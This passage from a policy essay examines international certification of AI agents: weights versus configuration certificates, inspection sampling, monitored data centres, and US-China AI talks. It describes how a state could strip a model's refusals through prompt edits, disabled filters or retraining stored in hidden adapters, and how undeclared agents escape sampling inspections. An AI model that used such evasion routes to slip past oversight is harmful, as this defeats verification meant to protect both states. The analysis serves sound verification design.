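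Both companies made these versions for their home government. So if A's companies developed the certified model, A is at least as likely as B to have a special version of it, and B should ask A the same questions.

B's ministry could reduce refusals by editing the system prompt, turning off a filter or retraining the model. Editing the prompt would leave both the weights certificate and the release certificate valid. Turning off a filter would invalidate only the release certificate. Retraining would invalidate both if it changed the certified weights file, but an inspector who checks only that file could miss changes stored in a separate adapter.

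A may still know roughly what a retrained version can do. If the testers removed the model's refusals before measuring its capabilities, they have already examined something close to the government version. Their capability findings should still roughly apply, as long as B's retraining only reduced refusals and taught the model no new skills. Retraining would therefore formally void a certificate on the weights even though its capability findings may still be largely correct, while the first two changes, which may make the agent behave quite differently, would leave it formally valid.

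The layered certificate handles this better because it can keep the capability findings while ending the behaviour findings. By the end of the year, A would have no valid finding about how B's agent behaves, but it would at least know that it had to retest the agent or treat it as untested. If B does not report its changes and no inspection reveals them, the layered certificate will mislead A just as a certificate on the configuration would.

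### Are there too many configurations?

Certifying every configuration separately would take far too many testers. Suppose B's government runs 500 agents and changes each of them once a month. If each test takes 20 working days, which the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations, the tests would need 120,000 team-days a year, or about 545 full-time teams working 220 days each. Testing ten sets of weights twice a year would need about two teams.

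But many of the 500 agents will resemble each other. Suppose they fall into 12 families, each with the same weights, scaffold and kinds of tool. If testers examine five randomly chosen members of each family twice a year, they need 2,400 team-days a year, or 11 teams, which is a lot for a treaty to require but not absurd.

The weak point is the assumption that members of a family behave alike. Gringras found that the wording of one instruction could make review chains with the same number of steps give very different results. A certifier could define families more narrowly, for example by requiring identical internal prompts, but would then have more families to test. Five tests per family would also reveal only fairly common problems.

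Inspectors would also have to check that agents still match their family's description. If they visit *n* agents at random and a share *f* of all agents breaks the conditions, the chance of visiting at least one offender is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the agents break the conditions, 45 visits give a 90% chance of finding one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 36%. A ministry that cheats with one important agent out of 500 would therefore probably escape detection. Sampling makes the number of configurations manageable, but inspectors can't select an agent that B never declared.

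### Are weights the only practical point of control?

Hidden configurations are a good reason to focus the certificate on weights. Only a few companies can produce the most capable models, and B can't build an agent on one without a copy of its weights or access to them. Once B has a copy, A has little influence over what B adds to it.

This is a sound argument for controlling the weights, but a certificate on the weights still isn't evidence about the agent. Capability findings can help A decide whether to release a copy. If no configuration that competent testers built came close to being capable of serious harm, A may not need to know much about B's agent. If one was capable of it, A should hesitate to hand over the weights, even if the model is certified to refuse harmful requests in its original form.

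A company in A could instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to B. The company could then see B's prompts and tool calls, and it would control the filters. That would make the configuration much easier to check, but B's ministry would be sending its files to a company under a rival's jurisdiction. For many government uses, B would probably prefer a weaker model that it could run itself.

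Scher and Thiergart mention a speculative compromise. B would run most of the model, but a small part of the calculation, such as a single layer, would run in a monitored data centre. No copy could then work without the monitors noticing. This depends on the missing part being very hard to reproduce, and a capable state with the rest of the weights would have a strong incentive to try. Even if the method worked, the monitors would mainly learn that someone was using the model, and little about the tools connected to it.

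### How much will states disclose?

Talks between the United States and China offer some evidence of what rivals will accept. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round that month. The two sides set the next round for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

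An exchange of testing methods is the closest item to certification on the public agenda. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. But China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Sharing methods also would not commit either government to accepting the other's results. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

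Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

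The agreement Bessent described restricts how a system is configured, because the same weights can run with or without a person's approval. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether one approval would cover a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. A certifier would need an answer before testing anything. To check compliance, each state would then have to examine the other's military command systems, which are among the secrets states guard most closely. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work in practice.

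Few observers expect the talks to go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. VOA also reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the United States is unlikely for now to support an international certifying body like the one Trager and colleagues proposed.

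The objection that states will refuse disclosure therefore looks correct for military and intelligence systems, but it is less convincing for civilian ones. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Findings about the capabilities of models already on sale could qualify, because a state can report what such a model did in its tests without revealing anything about its own ministries. The state would have to leave out details that would help an attacker, such as a working exploit.

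Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can monitor the data centres without seeing the military sites. The planned US-China incident channel could carry the warnings that trigger a retest. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

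If a state won't let anyone inspect its military agents, the certificate should list them as excluded. Otherwise the other state may assume that a valid certificate for the civilian model covers them too.
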